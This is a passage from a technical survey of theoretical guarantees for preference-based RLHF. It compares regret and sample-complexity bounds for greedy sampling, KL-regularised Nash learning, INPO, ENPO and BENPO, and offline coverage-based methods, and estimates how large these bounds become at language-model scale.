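With the best T₀, the regret bound is of order √(rT/β) / C_min². Exploring first usually gives regret of order T^(2/3), so the squared error lowers the bound by a factor of T^(1/6). Lee and colleagues also prove a T^(2/3) bound that doesn't depend on β, of order (rT²/C_min⁴)^(1/3).

In the abstract of the conference version, Lee and colleagues omit C_min from both rates and describe them as free of any polynomial dependence on d. This is true only of the explicit factors, because 1/C_min is at least d and the √T rate therefore contains a hidden factor of at least d².

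### The bounds at the size of a language model

Suppose the features are a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so d = 4,096, and C_min has its best possible value, 1/d. The √T bound for greedy sampling is then d^2.5 √T, which is below T/2 only when T exceeds 4d⁵. This and the following figures are calculated from the published rates with constants, logarithms and κ set to one. Lee and colleagues do not report them. The table assumes r = 1.

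| Features (d) | Greedy sampling: √T bound below T/2 | Greedy sampling: average gap of 0.05 | Explore-then-commit: smallest T allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 130,000 | 13 million | 33,000 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^12 | 10^10 |
| 4,096 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

Eight billion people each making one comparison per second would need about 18 years to reach the threshold of 4.6 × 10^18 comparisons. Including the omitted logarithm raises the threshold more than a thousandfold, and including κ raises it by another factor of about 21 if the model allows win rates of up to 95%. The polylogarithmic bound doesn't help at this size either, because at β = 0.1 it only becomes smaller than the √T bound after about 10^20 comparisons.

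The theorem for explore-then-commit applies only if T is at least of order dr/C_min⁴, which is d⁵ or about 1.2 × 10^18. This is more than the 40d⁴ comparisons, or about 10^16, after which the √T bound with β = 0.1 would fall below T/2. The estimation result behind the theorem requires d⁵ rounds of exploration alone, so if T₀ takes the value that gives the √T rate, T must be at least 4.7 × 10^20. A developer who cares only about the final model could stop after exploring, but would still need about 10^18 labels.

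With eight features, a large labelling project could meet the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues use embeddings this small, but their model learns them from the comparisons, while the theorems assume that the features are known from the start. A fixed hidden state of 4,096 numbers fits that assumption better.

Part of the growth in d comes from the algorithms and their proofs. If each of K responses has its own feature, then d = K and the model allows every preference function with win rates in its range. Greedy sampling's bound then requires about K⁵/ε² comparisons for an unregularised gap of ε, while sparring needs about K/ε².

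The general result of Wang and colleagues also gives a smaller number. The eluder dimension is of order d² and the logarithm of the effective size of the class is of order dr, so their bound is about d³r/ε² comparisons for a duality gap of ε. For d = 4,096, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10^12, without any assumption about C_min. But their learner has to plan with a set of possible matrices, while greedy sampling needs only one estimate. Like Ye and colleagues, Lee and colleagues assume an equilibrium oracle, so the number of labels no longer depends on K, but the computation still does.

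### Feature diversity

Lee and colleagues defend their assumption of feature diversity on theoretical and practical grounds. A greedy learner doesn't seek out uncertain responses, so proofs about greedy methods usually assume diverse data. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that faster rates that exploit low rank require some coverage. They also argue that developers already collect varied responses by sampling from several language models or at different temperatures.

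However, C_min can be small even when responses vary in wording, length and tone, because they may still barely change along some of the 4,096 directions. If one direction accounts for only a millionth of the feature vectors' average squared length, C_min is at most 10^−6, and the threshold for greedy sampling rises from 4.6 × 10^18 to at least 10^21. A developer could drop a direction that no response uses, but not one that rare responses use and that might determine whether they win. Lee and colleagues' experiments use small sets of random feature vectors, so they don't show how large C_min is for a language model.

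Lee and colleagues give a procedure for finding a good exploration policy, so the learner doesn't have to know one in advance. The procedure repeatedly picks the response whose features the data cover least. After about d²/C_min² rounds, it yields a policy whose coverage is at most about d times worse than the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds doesn't grow with T, but it is at least 3 × 10^14 for 4,096 features, and the poorer coverage raises the threshold for greedy sampling to about 2 × 10^22.

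Lee and colleagues acknowledge that feature diversity may be too restrictive for RLHF in general. They suggest local anti-concentration as a possible replacement, a condition under which Kim and Oh proved logarithmic regret for greedy learners in linear bandit problems in 2024. It is an open question whether greedy sampling would keep its polylogarithmic regret under such a condition. Even if C_min were removed from the √T bound without another factor taking its place, the bound would remain vacuous until T exceeded 4d⁴, or about 10^15 comparisons for 4,096 features.

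## Proofs for games regularised towards a reference policy

A learner doesn't need feature diversity if the game penalises both players for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty keeps the equilibrium and its strongest opponent so close to the reference policy that the learner can learn enough about both from comparisons with the reference policy's responses. The resulting regret bounds grow only logarithmically in T and don't contain K, but the simplest algorithm's bound includes a factor of exp(1/β), where β is the KL weight. When β is small enough for the guarantee to cover every response, this factor is larger than K².

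### How far the equilibrium can move

For a single prompt, the equilibrium of the regularised game satisfies

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(P(a beats π) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the exponential lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of these exponentials over responses drawn from π₀, so it lies in the same range. Hence

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ exp(1/β)

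Wu and colleagues prove this for every policy of the same form, whatever win rates appear in the exponent. The bound therefore also applies to the equilibrium of any fitted preference function and to the strongest opponent of a policy π̂, which chooses response a with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(P(a beats π̂)/β). There is no such bound without the penalty, because the winning policy can then always give a single response that the reference policy almost never gives.

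Actual policies usually stay well inside the limits. In the three-response cycle at β = 0.1, no probability rises by more than about a quarter, although the limit allows a 22,000-fold increase. In the hidden-response example, suppose h always wins and all other pairs tie. Then h's win rate against any policy is exactly 0.5 higher than that of every other response, so the equilibrium multiplies the odds of h by exp(1/(2β)), or about 148 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives h one time in a thousand, the equilibrium gives it 13% of the time, but if the reference probability is one in a billion, the equilibrium still almost never gives h.

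### From squared errors to logarithmic regret

Wu and colleagues use greedy sampling, as in the bilinear model, but fit a general preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood. Each pair contains one response from π̂, the equilibrium of the fitted game, and one from π₀, which serves as the exploration policy. The learner doesn't calculate its uncertainty about any response, a calculation that Ye and colleagues' exploring opponent requires.

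Wu and colleagues assume realisability. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem bounds the regret by a quantity of order

exp(1/β) × d × ln(T|class|/δ)

where d is an eluder coefficient defined for pairs of responses instead of pairs of policies. This is the stronger kind of regret, summed over regularised gaps. They describe it as the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences and point out that Ye and colleagues' earlier result implies only √T.

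A short argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let π̃ be the strongest opponent of π̂ in the true game. Then

π̂(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(P̂(a beats π̂) / β)

π̃(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(P(a beats π̂) / β)

The two policies differ only because the first uses fitted win rates and the second uses true ones. An opponent who copies π̂ gets a value of exactly one half, so the gap is what the opponent gains by switching to π̃. For an objective with a KL penalty, that gain is

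gap(π̂) = β KL(π̂ ‖ π̃)

The KL divergence between two policies of this form is at most half the average squared difference between their exponents, where the average is over responses from some policy in between. Therefore

gap(π̂) ≤ (1/(2β)) × average of [P(a beats π̂) − P̂(a beats π̂)]²

The learner doesn't know the policy in between, but its exponent is a mixture of two win rates, so its probabilities are also at most exp(1/β) times those of π₀. Averaging over π₀ instead gives

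gap(π̂) ≤ (exp(1/β)/(2β)) × average squared error of P̂ on pairs from π̂ and π₀

Greedy sampling labels exactly these pairs. The maximum-likelihood fit has a total squared error of about ln(T|class|/δ) on past pairs, and d limits how much the errors on new pairs can exceed this. Over T rounds, the squared errors therefore add up to about d ln(T|class|/δ). Without the penalty, the bound depends on the sum of the errors themselves, which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits to about √(T d ln(T|class|/δ)).

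Wu and colleagues take a longer route. They compare π̂ with the best reply to π̃, so they also have to bound the effect of exchanging one opponent for another, and they apply the limit on probability ratios several times. The last line of their proof multiplies d and the logarithm by

(4/β) exp(3/β) × (4 exp(6/β)/β² + 1)

which is of order exp(9/β)/β³, although the theorem states exp(1/β). The shorter argument recovers the stated exponent, with an additional factor of 1/β.

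### The size of the factor

A bound of order √(dT ln|class|), like the one Wang and colleagues prove for the unregularised game, gives an average gap of ε after about d ln|class|/ε² comparisons. The logarithmic bound gives the same gap after about exp(1/β) d ln|class|/(βε) comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms of T, the logarithmic bound requires fewer comparisons only if ε is below β exp(−1/β).

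| KL weight β | exp(1/β) | Factor at the end of the published proof | Target gap below which the logarithmic bound is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 130,000 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2 × 10^43 | 0.0000045 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | 10^398 | 4 × 10^−46 |

The last column uses the shorter argument. At β = 1, the logarithmic bound is better for almost every useful target, but the equilibrium barely differs from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the logarithmic bound is better only for gaps far too small to measure.

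This example uses d = 1,000 and ln|class| near 1,000, as in the earlier calculation for Ye and colleagues. At β = 0.1, the logarithmic bound drops below T/2 after about 4 × 10^11 comparisons and guarantees an average gap of 0.1 after about 2 × 10^12. A √T bound would need about 10^8 comparisons for the same guarantee. At β = 0.01, the logarithmic bound is vacuous until about 5 × 10^51 comparisons. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

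### What the guarantee implies about win rates

A regularised gap converts directly into a bound on win rates. Suppose a policy π has a regularised gap of g. Writing out the definition for any opponent π′ gives

1/2 − P(π beats π′) ≤ g + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The last term can only reduce π's shortfall against π′, so the shortfall is at most g + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀). The guarantee is strong when π′ is close to the reference policy π₀ and weakens as KL(π′ ‖ π₀) grows.

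At β = 0.1, the bound is useful against rivals that choose among the reference policy's own answers. If a rival draws n answers from π₀ and submits the best of them, by any ranking, its KL divergence from π₀ is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. An equilibrium policy, which has g = 0, therefore wins at least 43% of the time against the best of four answers and at least 18% against the best of 64. The bound is vacuous for more than about 400 answers.

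A rival that always gives the same response, one with reference probability e^(−k), has a divergence of k. As with Nash-MD's equilibrium, the guarantee is informative about this rival, even with g = 0, only if

β < 1/(2k)

But then exp(1/β) is larger than exp(2k), which is the inverse square of the response's reference probability. With a uniform reference policy over K responses, k is ln K for every response, and the factor in the regret bound exceeds K². The bound therefore still depends on the number of actions, through the KL weight. To guarantee a win rate of 45% against every response, β has to be at most 0.05/ln K, which makes the factor at least K^20, or 10^60 for a thousand responses. Sparring needs about K/ε² duels and no penalty.

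A language model's reference policy is far from uniform, but long answers still have tiny probabilities under it. Consider an answer of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half. The model could easily write this answer, yet k is about 69. For the guarantee to cover a rival that always gives this answer, β must be below 0.0072, and exp(1/β) then exceeds 10^60.

This also explains how logarithmic regret is compatible with the lower bound of order √(KT). In the hidden-response example with a thousand responses, where h wins 55% of its duels, a learner that picks at random has an unregularised gap of about 0.05. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, its regularised gap is only 0.000015. The penalty for moving towards h cancels most of an opponent's gain, so never finding h adds very little to the learner's regularised gap. A smaller β would make this gap larger, but it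 would also increase the exponential factor.

### An example where the current policy explores too little

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that an exponential dependence is real for at least one popular kind of method. They study INPO, Zhang and colleagues' self-play method, which draws both responses in every pair from the current policy. They ask whether a policy that changes from round to round explores enough by itself.

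Their example has one prompt and three responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a ties with c. The reference policy gives b almost all of the time, and gives a and c with probability

q = exp(−1/(4β))

each. As long as INPO has seen only b, every comparison is between b and itself. Its training loss then takes the same value for every policy, so the reference policy is a valid minimiser and INPO may simply keep it. In each round it draws n pairs, or 2n responses, and the probability that any of them is a or c is at most 4nq. If

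4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β))

then with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO never leaves the reference policy during the whole run.

The reference policy is a poor result here. An opponent who always answers a wins nearly every comparison and pays a penalty of β ln(1/q), which is exactly one quarter. The regularised gap is therefore about one quarter, and regret grows linearly with T. (The proof compares INPO with a restricted set of opponents and gets a smaller constant, about 0.04 at β = 0.01.)

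This lower bound does not apply at β = 0.1, because the proof requires β to be at most 1/(16 ln 2), or about 0.09. Even without that requirement, the condition would fail after a handful of pairs, since exp(2.5) is only about 12. At β = 0.01, exp(25) is about 7 × 10^10, so with δ = 0.05, INPO can label 900 million pairs and, with 95% probability, still have learned nothing. In their experiments with a language model, Nan and colleagues use KL weights between about 0.0006 and 0.0025. Even at 0.0025, the exponential is about 3 × 10^43.

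INPO nevertheless improved the model at that KL weight. The example is a worst case in which the reference policy almost never gives the only response worth learning about, and that response becomes rarer as β shrinks. A real language model usually produces answers of varying quality, so INPO can learn from its samples. The lower bound rules out a general guarantee for INPO with a small β, but doesn't predict how INPO will perform on a particular model.

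A variation of this example partly answers the question that Wu and colleagues leave open. Suppose the class contains only two preference functions, the true one and one in which all responses tie. Both fit the data equally well until a or c appears in a comparison, so maximum likelihood may select the function with only ties. The equilibrium for that function is the reference policy, so greedy sampling draws both responses from π₀, as INPO does. It needs on the order of exp(1/(4β)) comparisons to rule out this fit, although ln|class| is below one and d grows only logarithmically. Greedy sampling therefore cannot avoid some exponential factor, at least if the wrong function is chosen when both fit equally well. The exponent in this lower bound is a quarter of the one in the upper bound.

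### Adversarial exploration

Nan and colleagues propose an algorithm called Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which adds a second policy, the explorer. In every round, ENPO

1. collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer;
2. estimates how often each response collected so far beats the current policy, by comparing it with fresh samples from that policy;
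3. fits the next policy to these win rates, with an extra term that favours the current policy's own recent responses;
4. chooses a new explorer.

The fit in the third step approximates an exact multiplicative-weights update with a KL penalty, the same update that INPO is designed to follow. The extra term keeps the new policy close to the current one, so that errors in unfamiliar regions can't distort it.

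ENPO removes the exponential through its choice of explorer. It searches its policy class for an alternative to the new policy and an explorer that would expose the difference between them. For each response, it computes the log-ratio of the new policy's probability to the alternative's. It averages this log-ratio separately over responses from the explorer and responses from the current policy, which the new policy will replace. The score is the squared difference between the two averages, divided by the squared differences on the pairs already collected. This score has the same structure as Ye and colleagues' information ratio, but it measures disagreement between policies and needs no explicit preference model.

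In the three-response example, the pairs collected at the start contain only b. These data don't contradict policies that disagree about a or c, so the denominator is close to its minimum. The class also contains the equilibrium, which produces b only about 1% of the time at β = 0.01. An explorer that samples with the equilibrium's probabilities exposes a large disagreement and produces response a almost immediately, whereas INPO would need billions of samples.

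The proof needs this because the regret of the current policy depends on its error against a rival that may lie anywhere in the class. No rival has a higher score than the explorer, so the errors on the explorer's pairs control the errors against all rivals. Nan and colleagues measure the total by the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC), written S here. It adds up, over T rounds, how large a disagreement can be on the new pairs relative to the old ones. If log-probabilities are linear in p features, the determinant argument from the eluder coefficient gives an S of about p, up to a logarithm. The regret is then at most of order

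√(ST) × L / β²

where L collects the logarithms. The hidden constant depends on how far apart the policies in the class can be. The theorem covers the average policy or the best of the policies, so the weaker kind of regret is enough.

The bound depends polynomially on β but is still large. At β = 0.1, with δ = 0.05 and all other constants at their lowest possible values, it drops below T/2 only after about 3 × 10^13 rounds. Round t also uses about t³ comparisons, since ENPO re-estimates the win rates of all old responses against each new policy. The total is about 10^53 labels, far more than greedy sampling's 4 × 10^11 in the example above. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to minimise the batch size and name this as future work. Removing the exponential therefore matters mainly for small β, where the polynomial bound, like the exponential one, requires an impractical number of labels.

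The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The policy class must be finite and contain the reference policy, the equilibrium, and the exact update of every policy in the class that isn't already close to the equilibrium. A fixed neural network architecture may not satisfy the last condition. Finding the explorer requires a search over pairs of policies, which takes too much computation for a language model. The practical version, DENPO, replaces this search with a surrogate that the theorem doesn't cover, though in its best settings it outscored INPO on chat benchmarks.

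### Logarithmic regret without the exponential

Nan and colleagues also give a variant, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), whose regret is at most of order

d ln(T|class|/δ) / β

This guarantee combines the logarithmic growth of greedy sampling with a mild dependence on β. BENPO fits an explicit preference function and needs an oracle for the equilibrium of the fitted game, whereas ENPO avoids both. For each prompt, BENPO also searches all possible responses for the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

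The short argument for greedy sampling shows why this search helps. It bounded the gap by 1/(2β) times an average squared error, with responses drawn from an unknown policy between π̂ and π̃. Averaging over the reference policy instead introduced a factor of exp(1/β). If each pair contains one response from π̂ and the response with the greatest uncertainty against it, that uncertainty is at least as large as the average over responses from any policy, including the unknown one. The factor disappears, and the reference policy no longer has to produce every important response by chance.

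| Method | Responses in each pair | Regret in the regularised game, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Both from the current policy | In the worst case linear in T for up to about exp(1/(4β)) pairs |
| Greedy sampling | Current policy and reference policy | exp(1/β) × dL/β |
| ENPO | Earlier policy and explorer | √(ST) × L/β² |
| BENPO | Current policy and most uncertain response | dL/β |

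With d and L near 1,000 and β = 0.1, BENPO's bound guarantees an average gap of 0.1 after about 10^8 comparisons, the same number as a √T bound. For any target gap smaller than β, BENPO's bound needs fewer comparisons than the √T bound. This is a large improvement on greedy sampling, whose bound needs fewer only for target gaps below 0.0000045.

The advantage disappears if the aim is a high win rate against every response. To limit the total shortfall to ε, a developer could allow ε/2 for the regularised gap and ε/2 for the penalty on the opponent. With a uniform reference policy, β is then ε/(2 ln K), and BENPO needs about 4 ln K × dL/ε² comparisons. Wang and colleagues' bound for the unregularised game is dL/ε², so using the regularised game multiplies the count by 4 ln K, or about 4,600 for 10^500 responses. This factor is still logarithmic in K, compared with at least K² for greedy sampling.

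No exploration method can remove the exponential factor for every class of preferences. Suppose there are K = exp(1/(4β)) responses, the reference policy is uniform, and a hidden response h always wins. An opponent who always gives h incurs a penalty of β ln K = 1/4, so any policy that hasn't found h has a regularised gap of about one quarter or more. Every algorithm needs on the order of K duels to find h. The bounds for ENPO and BENPO still hold because their complexity measures are large for this class. For BENPO, d is about K, as it was for the hidden-response functions in the unregularised game. BENPO incurs the exponential factor only when the class is hard to explore, whereas greedy sampling incurs it for every class.

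Other results avoid exp(1/β) by restricting the preferences. The bilinear bounds, for example, assume feature diversity. Nan and colleagues count Lee and colleagues' result among those with an exponential factor, but the published rates contain only 1/β and the coverage constant C_min. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies games that can last several steps. Nan and colleagues, who cite it as a motivation for BENPO, report that it obtains logarithmic regret without the exponential factor when the payoffs are linear in known features.

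These features describe pairs of actions, and Lee and colleagues object that RLHF usually supplies features only for single responses. A learner can build pair features by multiplying the features of two responses, but a hidden state of 4,096 numbers then gives about 8.4 million pair features, one for each free parameter of the bilinear model. The guarantee thus avoids an exponential dependence on 1/β but has a large polynomial dependence on the number of features.

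### The same factor in reward-based RLHF

The exponential doesn't come from cyclic preferences. For Bradley-Terry preferences, Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling also has logarithmic regret, and the proof ends with a factor of

(4/β) exp(2/β + 1)

or about 5 × 10^10 at β = 0.1. The exponent is smaller than in their proof for general preferences because there is no opponent whose policy changes with the estimate. They compare this with earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who reach the same growth in T by optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that greedy sampling has a worse constant than this approach, and argue that it makes up for it by being cheaper to compute.

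Reward-based proofs can contain a second exponential factor, which grows with the range of the rewards. When one response is far better than another, labellers almost always choose it, so it is hard to infer the size of the difference from their choices. This effect produced the factor of 22,000 in Ye and colleagues' analysis of Bradley-Terry models. Wu and colleagues keep all rewards between 0 and 1, so a response never wins more than 73% of the time and the factor is a small constant. The KL weight does not affect this factor.

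The online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) can fail in a similar way to INPO. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and its online version draws new responses from the current policy. Nan and colleagues explain that online DPO can miss a high-reward response for exponentially many rounds if the reference policy rarely gives it. XPO, a method by Xie and colleagues, prevents this by adding one term to the training loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy, which pushes the learner towards less familiar ones.

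ENPO's extra term has the opposite effect, raising the probability of the current policy's own responses. With a reward, a learner that is optimistic about an untried response tries it and finds out directly whether the policy should use it. In a game, the learner also has to know which responses would beat its current policy, including ones it should never give itself. In ENPO, the explorer therefore searches for these responses while the main policy stays cautious.

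## Proofs for learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot explore to find responses that beat its policy. If preferences come from a hidden score, comparisons that include the best responses are enough to learn a good policy. With general preferences, the dataset must also cover comparisons between the best responses and every possible opponent. The published bounds don't contain K, but most contain a coverage coefficient that grows at least in proportion to K if the responses are unrelated.

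### Coverage

Suppose that a dataset compares response a with response b with probability μ(a, b). To judge how a policy π fares against a policy π′, a learner needs data on the pairs that these policies produce. The coverage coefficient for π and π′ is the largest value, over all pairs, of

π(a) π′(b) / μ(a, b)

The coefficient equals one if the dataset contains pairs in exactly the proportions that the two policies would produce. It is infinite if the policies can produce a pair that the dataset cannot contain. A fitted preference function's average squared error on the policies' pairs is at most the coefficient times its average squared error on the data.

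Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover. The target policy is the one the learner is meant to match, here the von Neumann winner or the equilibrium of the regularised game.

| Coverage | Policies whose pairs the data must contain | Smallest possible coefficient with K responses |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | The target against itself | 1 |
| Unilateral | The target against every opponent | K |
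| All policies | Every policy against every other | K² |

Unilateral coverage is named for games in which one player deviates while the other keeps to the equilibrium. Its coefficient is at least K because the dataset must divide its comparisons among K possible opponents. A coefficient of K is optimistic because it requires one response in every pair to come from the winner, which nobody knew when collecting the data. If the pairs are uniformly random and the winner is a single response, the coefficient is K².

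A useful guarantee for a language model therefore has to exclude most opponents, or assume that win rates for different pairs are related.

### An opponent missing from the data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that covering the target alone is not enough for general preferences, even if the learner knows that the true preference function is one of two candidates.

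Their example has one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. In its simplest version, the dataset contains only a and b, each half of the time. Any two of a, b and c tie, and the two candidate functions disagree only about d.

| Response | Win rate against d, function 1 | Win rate against d, function 2 | Gap of always giving it, function 1 | Gap of always giving it, function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
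| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Always answering a is a von Neumann winner under function 1, and always answering b is one under function 2. The dataset contains many examples of both a and b, but under either function, each answer in a comparison has a 50% chance of winning. The learner therefore cannot determine whether d beats a or b, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

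Mixing responses helps only a little. Let s be the probability that a policy answers a or c. Under function 2, an opponent who always answers d makes the gap s/2. Under function 1, the same opponent makes the gap at least (π(b) − π(c))/2, and an opponent who always answers c makes it at least π(d)/2. The gap under function 1 is therefore at least the average of these bounds, which is at least (1 − 2s)/4. The gaps under the two functions add up to at least 1/4, so the learner's expected gap is at least 1/8 under one of them. A policy that answers b half of the time and c and d a quarter of the time each has a gap of exactly 1/8 under both.

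Huang and colleagues state a weaker bound, a duality gap of 1/8 on a scale where every gap is four times as large. Their printed proof omits policies with s between 1/4 and 1/2, but the argument above includes them. They took the idea from a 2022 result by Cui and Du on zero-sum games in general. Cui and Du's examples did not satisfy P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1, as preference games do, so preference games could still have been easier.

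The impossibility comes from a single response that is missing from the dataset, and it arises even in this example with only four responses. A large K makes missing responses unavoidable, because a billion comparisons contain at most two billion of the 10^500 possible responses.

### Why a hidden score helps

With Bradley-Terry preferences, the two functions in the table are impossible. If a and b tie, they have the same score, so d must beat both equally often. Covering the target is also more informative, because if the dataset contains the best response, no missing response can have a higher score, and the learner only has to match the best score in the data. A policy whose average score is within ε of the best has a gap of at most ε/4, because the logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4.

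The learner still has to avoid responses whose scores it overestimates because it has little data on them. The usual remedy is pessimism, or judging each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data. Huang and colleagues implement pessimism with a penalty based on the χ² divergence. Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss.

Write C(π) for the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over responses drawn from π. The χ² penalty is (C(π) − 1)/2 times a weight β. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is about 14 and the χ² divergence about 500,000. The error of the fitted scores can grow with the square root of C(π), which is 1,000 for this policy. The KL penalty is too small to offset an error that grows this fast, but the χ² penalty is not. If the fitted scores have a typical error of e on the data, the learned policy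 falls short of a target π* by at most about

e√C(π*) + βC(π*) + e²/β

The middle term comes from penalising the target itself, and the last comes from the remaining overestimation. With β = e/√C(π*), all three terms equal e√C(π*), so the only coverage that matters is the target's.

The target can be any policy. A policy that draws 64 answers from π₀ and returns the best has a C of at most 64, because no answer becomes more than 64 times as likely as under π₀. If a policy always gives the same 100-token answer, and π₀ gives each token a probability of one half, C is about 10^30. The guarantee is useful for targets that choose among the reference policy's usual answers.

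### Pessimism against every opponent

With general preferences, pessimism has to take opponents into account. In the method of Ye and colleagues for fixed datasets, the learner

1. fits a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood;
2. keeps every function in the class whose squared differences from P̂ on the data add up to at most L = ln(|class|/δ);
3. scores each policy by its lowest regularised value over all opponents and all the functions it kept;
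4. returns the policy with the highest score.

With high probability, the true function is among those kept, so the returned policy's true value against its worst opponent is at least its score. That score is at least the equilibrium's score, so the gap is at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues the equilibrium. This amount depends on errors in the equilibrium's win rates, not the returned policy's.

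After n comparisons, the theorem bounds the regularised gap by

4√(2CL/n)

Here C measures unilateral coverage for the class of preference functions. A function in the class can differ from P̂ on the data and on the equilibrium's win rate against an opponent. C is the largest possible ratio, over all functions and opponents, of the squared difference in that win rate to the average squared difference on the data. If win rates for different pairs are related, as in a bilinear model with few features, C can be small even when most pairs are missing from the data. In the four-response example C is infinite, because the two functions match on all the data but differ on d.

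The bound falls below one half when n exceeds 128CL. For a large neural network, L alone makes this threshold impractical. A preference model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.28 × 10^11 bits. The class of all such models therefore has at most 2^(1.28 × 10^11) members, so ln|class| is up to about 9 × 10^10. The threshold is then about 10^13 × C comparisons, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires a hundred times as many.

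The bilinear models described earlier trained on about 80,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons and perfect coverage (C = 1), the bound is informative only if L is below 625, the equivalent of about 56 parameters of 16 bits each. Many settings of a network's parameters compute almost the same function, so counting those settings as one would give a smaller L, but L would have to shrink by a factor of more than a hundred million for the bound to be informative.

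C also grows with K when the K responses are unrelated. If the winner is a single response, the dataset must contain comparisons between it and each of the K − 1 others, so at least one of those pairs makes up at most 1/(K − 1) of the data. If the class allows any value for that pair's win rate, C is therefore at least K − 1. Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models, because long responses make the measured divergences between models very large.

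### Opponents near the reference policy

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee without the KL penalty, and it weakens gradually as opponents move away from the data. Their algorithm, Iterative χPO, fits one preference function by least squares and then runs self-play on it. In each round, it draws a response from the current policy for each prompt and calculates how all other responses fare against it. It then fits the next policy by regression on pairs drawn from π₀, with a penalty that combines the χ² and KL divergences. It outputs the average of all the policies.

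The penalty keeps every response at most roughly 1 + 1/β times as likely as it is under π₀. At β = 0.1, the limit is 11 times, whereas the KL penalty alone allows 22,000 times.

The theorem splits the gap into two parts. For any number C ≥ 1, consider the opponents whose χ² divergence from π₀ is at most C for every prompt. The first part is the extra amount by which the strongest opponent overall beats the learned policy, compared with the strongest opponent in this restricted set. The second is a statistical error of order

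C × ( V ln(|Π|/δ)/√m + ln(|Π||class|/δ)/√n )

where n is the number of labelled comparisons, m the number of unlabelled pairs, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and V a bound on the quantities in the regression. Unlabelled pairs are cheap, since the reference policy can generate as many as the developer wants.

In the four-response example, every opponent in the restricted set ties with every policy that the data cover, so the first part makes up the whole gap, which stays large. The theorem is more useful when some answer that π₀ gives fairly often beats the learned policy almost as often as the strongest opponent does. It also bounds the learned policy's shortfall against opponents in the restricted set by the statistical error alone. With C = 32, that set includes any opponent that submits the best of 64 reference answers.

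The bound still requires an enormous number of labels for neural networks. For a statistical error of ε, the number is proportional to C²/ε² times the square of the logarithm. (The discussion after the theorem gives C/ε², which does not follow from the stated bound.) If the policy and the preference model each have 8 billion parameters, the logarithm is about 1.8 × 10^11 and its square is about 3 × 10^22.

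Huang and colleagues contrast their method, Iterative χPO, with that of Ye and colleagues, which has to optimise over a whole set of preference functions. Iterative χPO needs only ordinary regression, but it assumes that the policy class contains the exact regularised update of each of its policies for every function in the preference function class. ENPO made a similar assumption in the online setting.

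### How the KL penalty replaces coverage

Wu and colleagues seem to contradict the impossibility theorem. Their offline algorithm fits a preference function by maximum likelihood and returns the equilibrium of the fitted regularised game, without any pessimism. They prove that it needs only "single-policy coverage" and a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε:

n ≥ (8/β) (exp(2/β) + (4/β²) exp(8/β)) × CL/ε

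The single policy is the reference policy π₀, however, and not the equilibrium. C is the coverage coefficient for π₀ against itself, so C = 1 if both responses in each pair come from π₀. (Wu and colleagues define C by the frequencies in the dataset, which would make it infinite whenever a response is missing, so they presumably mean the sampling probabilities.)

Covering the reference policy π₀ is enough because the KL penalty keeps the probabilities under the equilibrium and every policy's strongest opponent within a factor of exp(1/β) of those under π₀. Data from π₀ therefore cover the equilibrium against any such opponent, with a coefficient of at most exp(2/β). The theorem also excludes the example of Huang and colleagues, in which π₀ never gives the response d, because the theorem allows opponents to use only responses that π₀ can give. If π₀ gave d very rarely, an opponent who always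 answered d would incur a large KL penalty.

The two results are compatible because they concern different gaps. The impossibility theorem considers opponents that can give any response without penalty, while Wu and colleagues study opponents that are penalized for giving rare responses.

With C = 1, the constant that multiplies L/ε in greedy learning's bound is about 95,000 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10^39 at β = 0.1. The pessimistic method of Ye and colleagues also benefits from the KL penalty. Its proof needs the data to cover the equilibrium against only one opponent, the strongest in the pessimistic game, so with data from π₀ the method needs at most 32 exp(2/β) L/ε² comparisons. Greedy learning therefore has the better bound only for gaps ε below 0.0025 at β = 1, and below about 10^−29 at β = 0.1.

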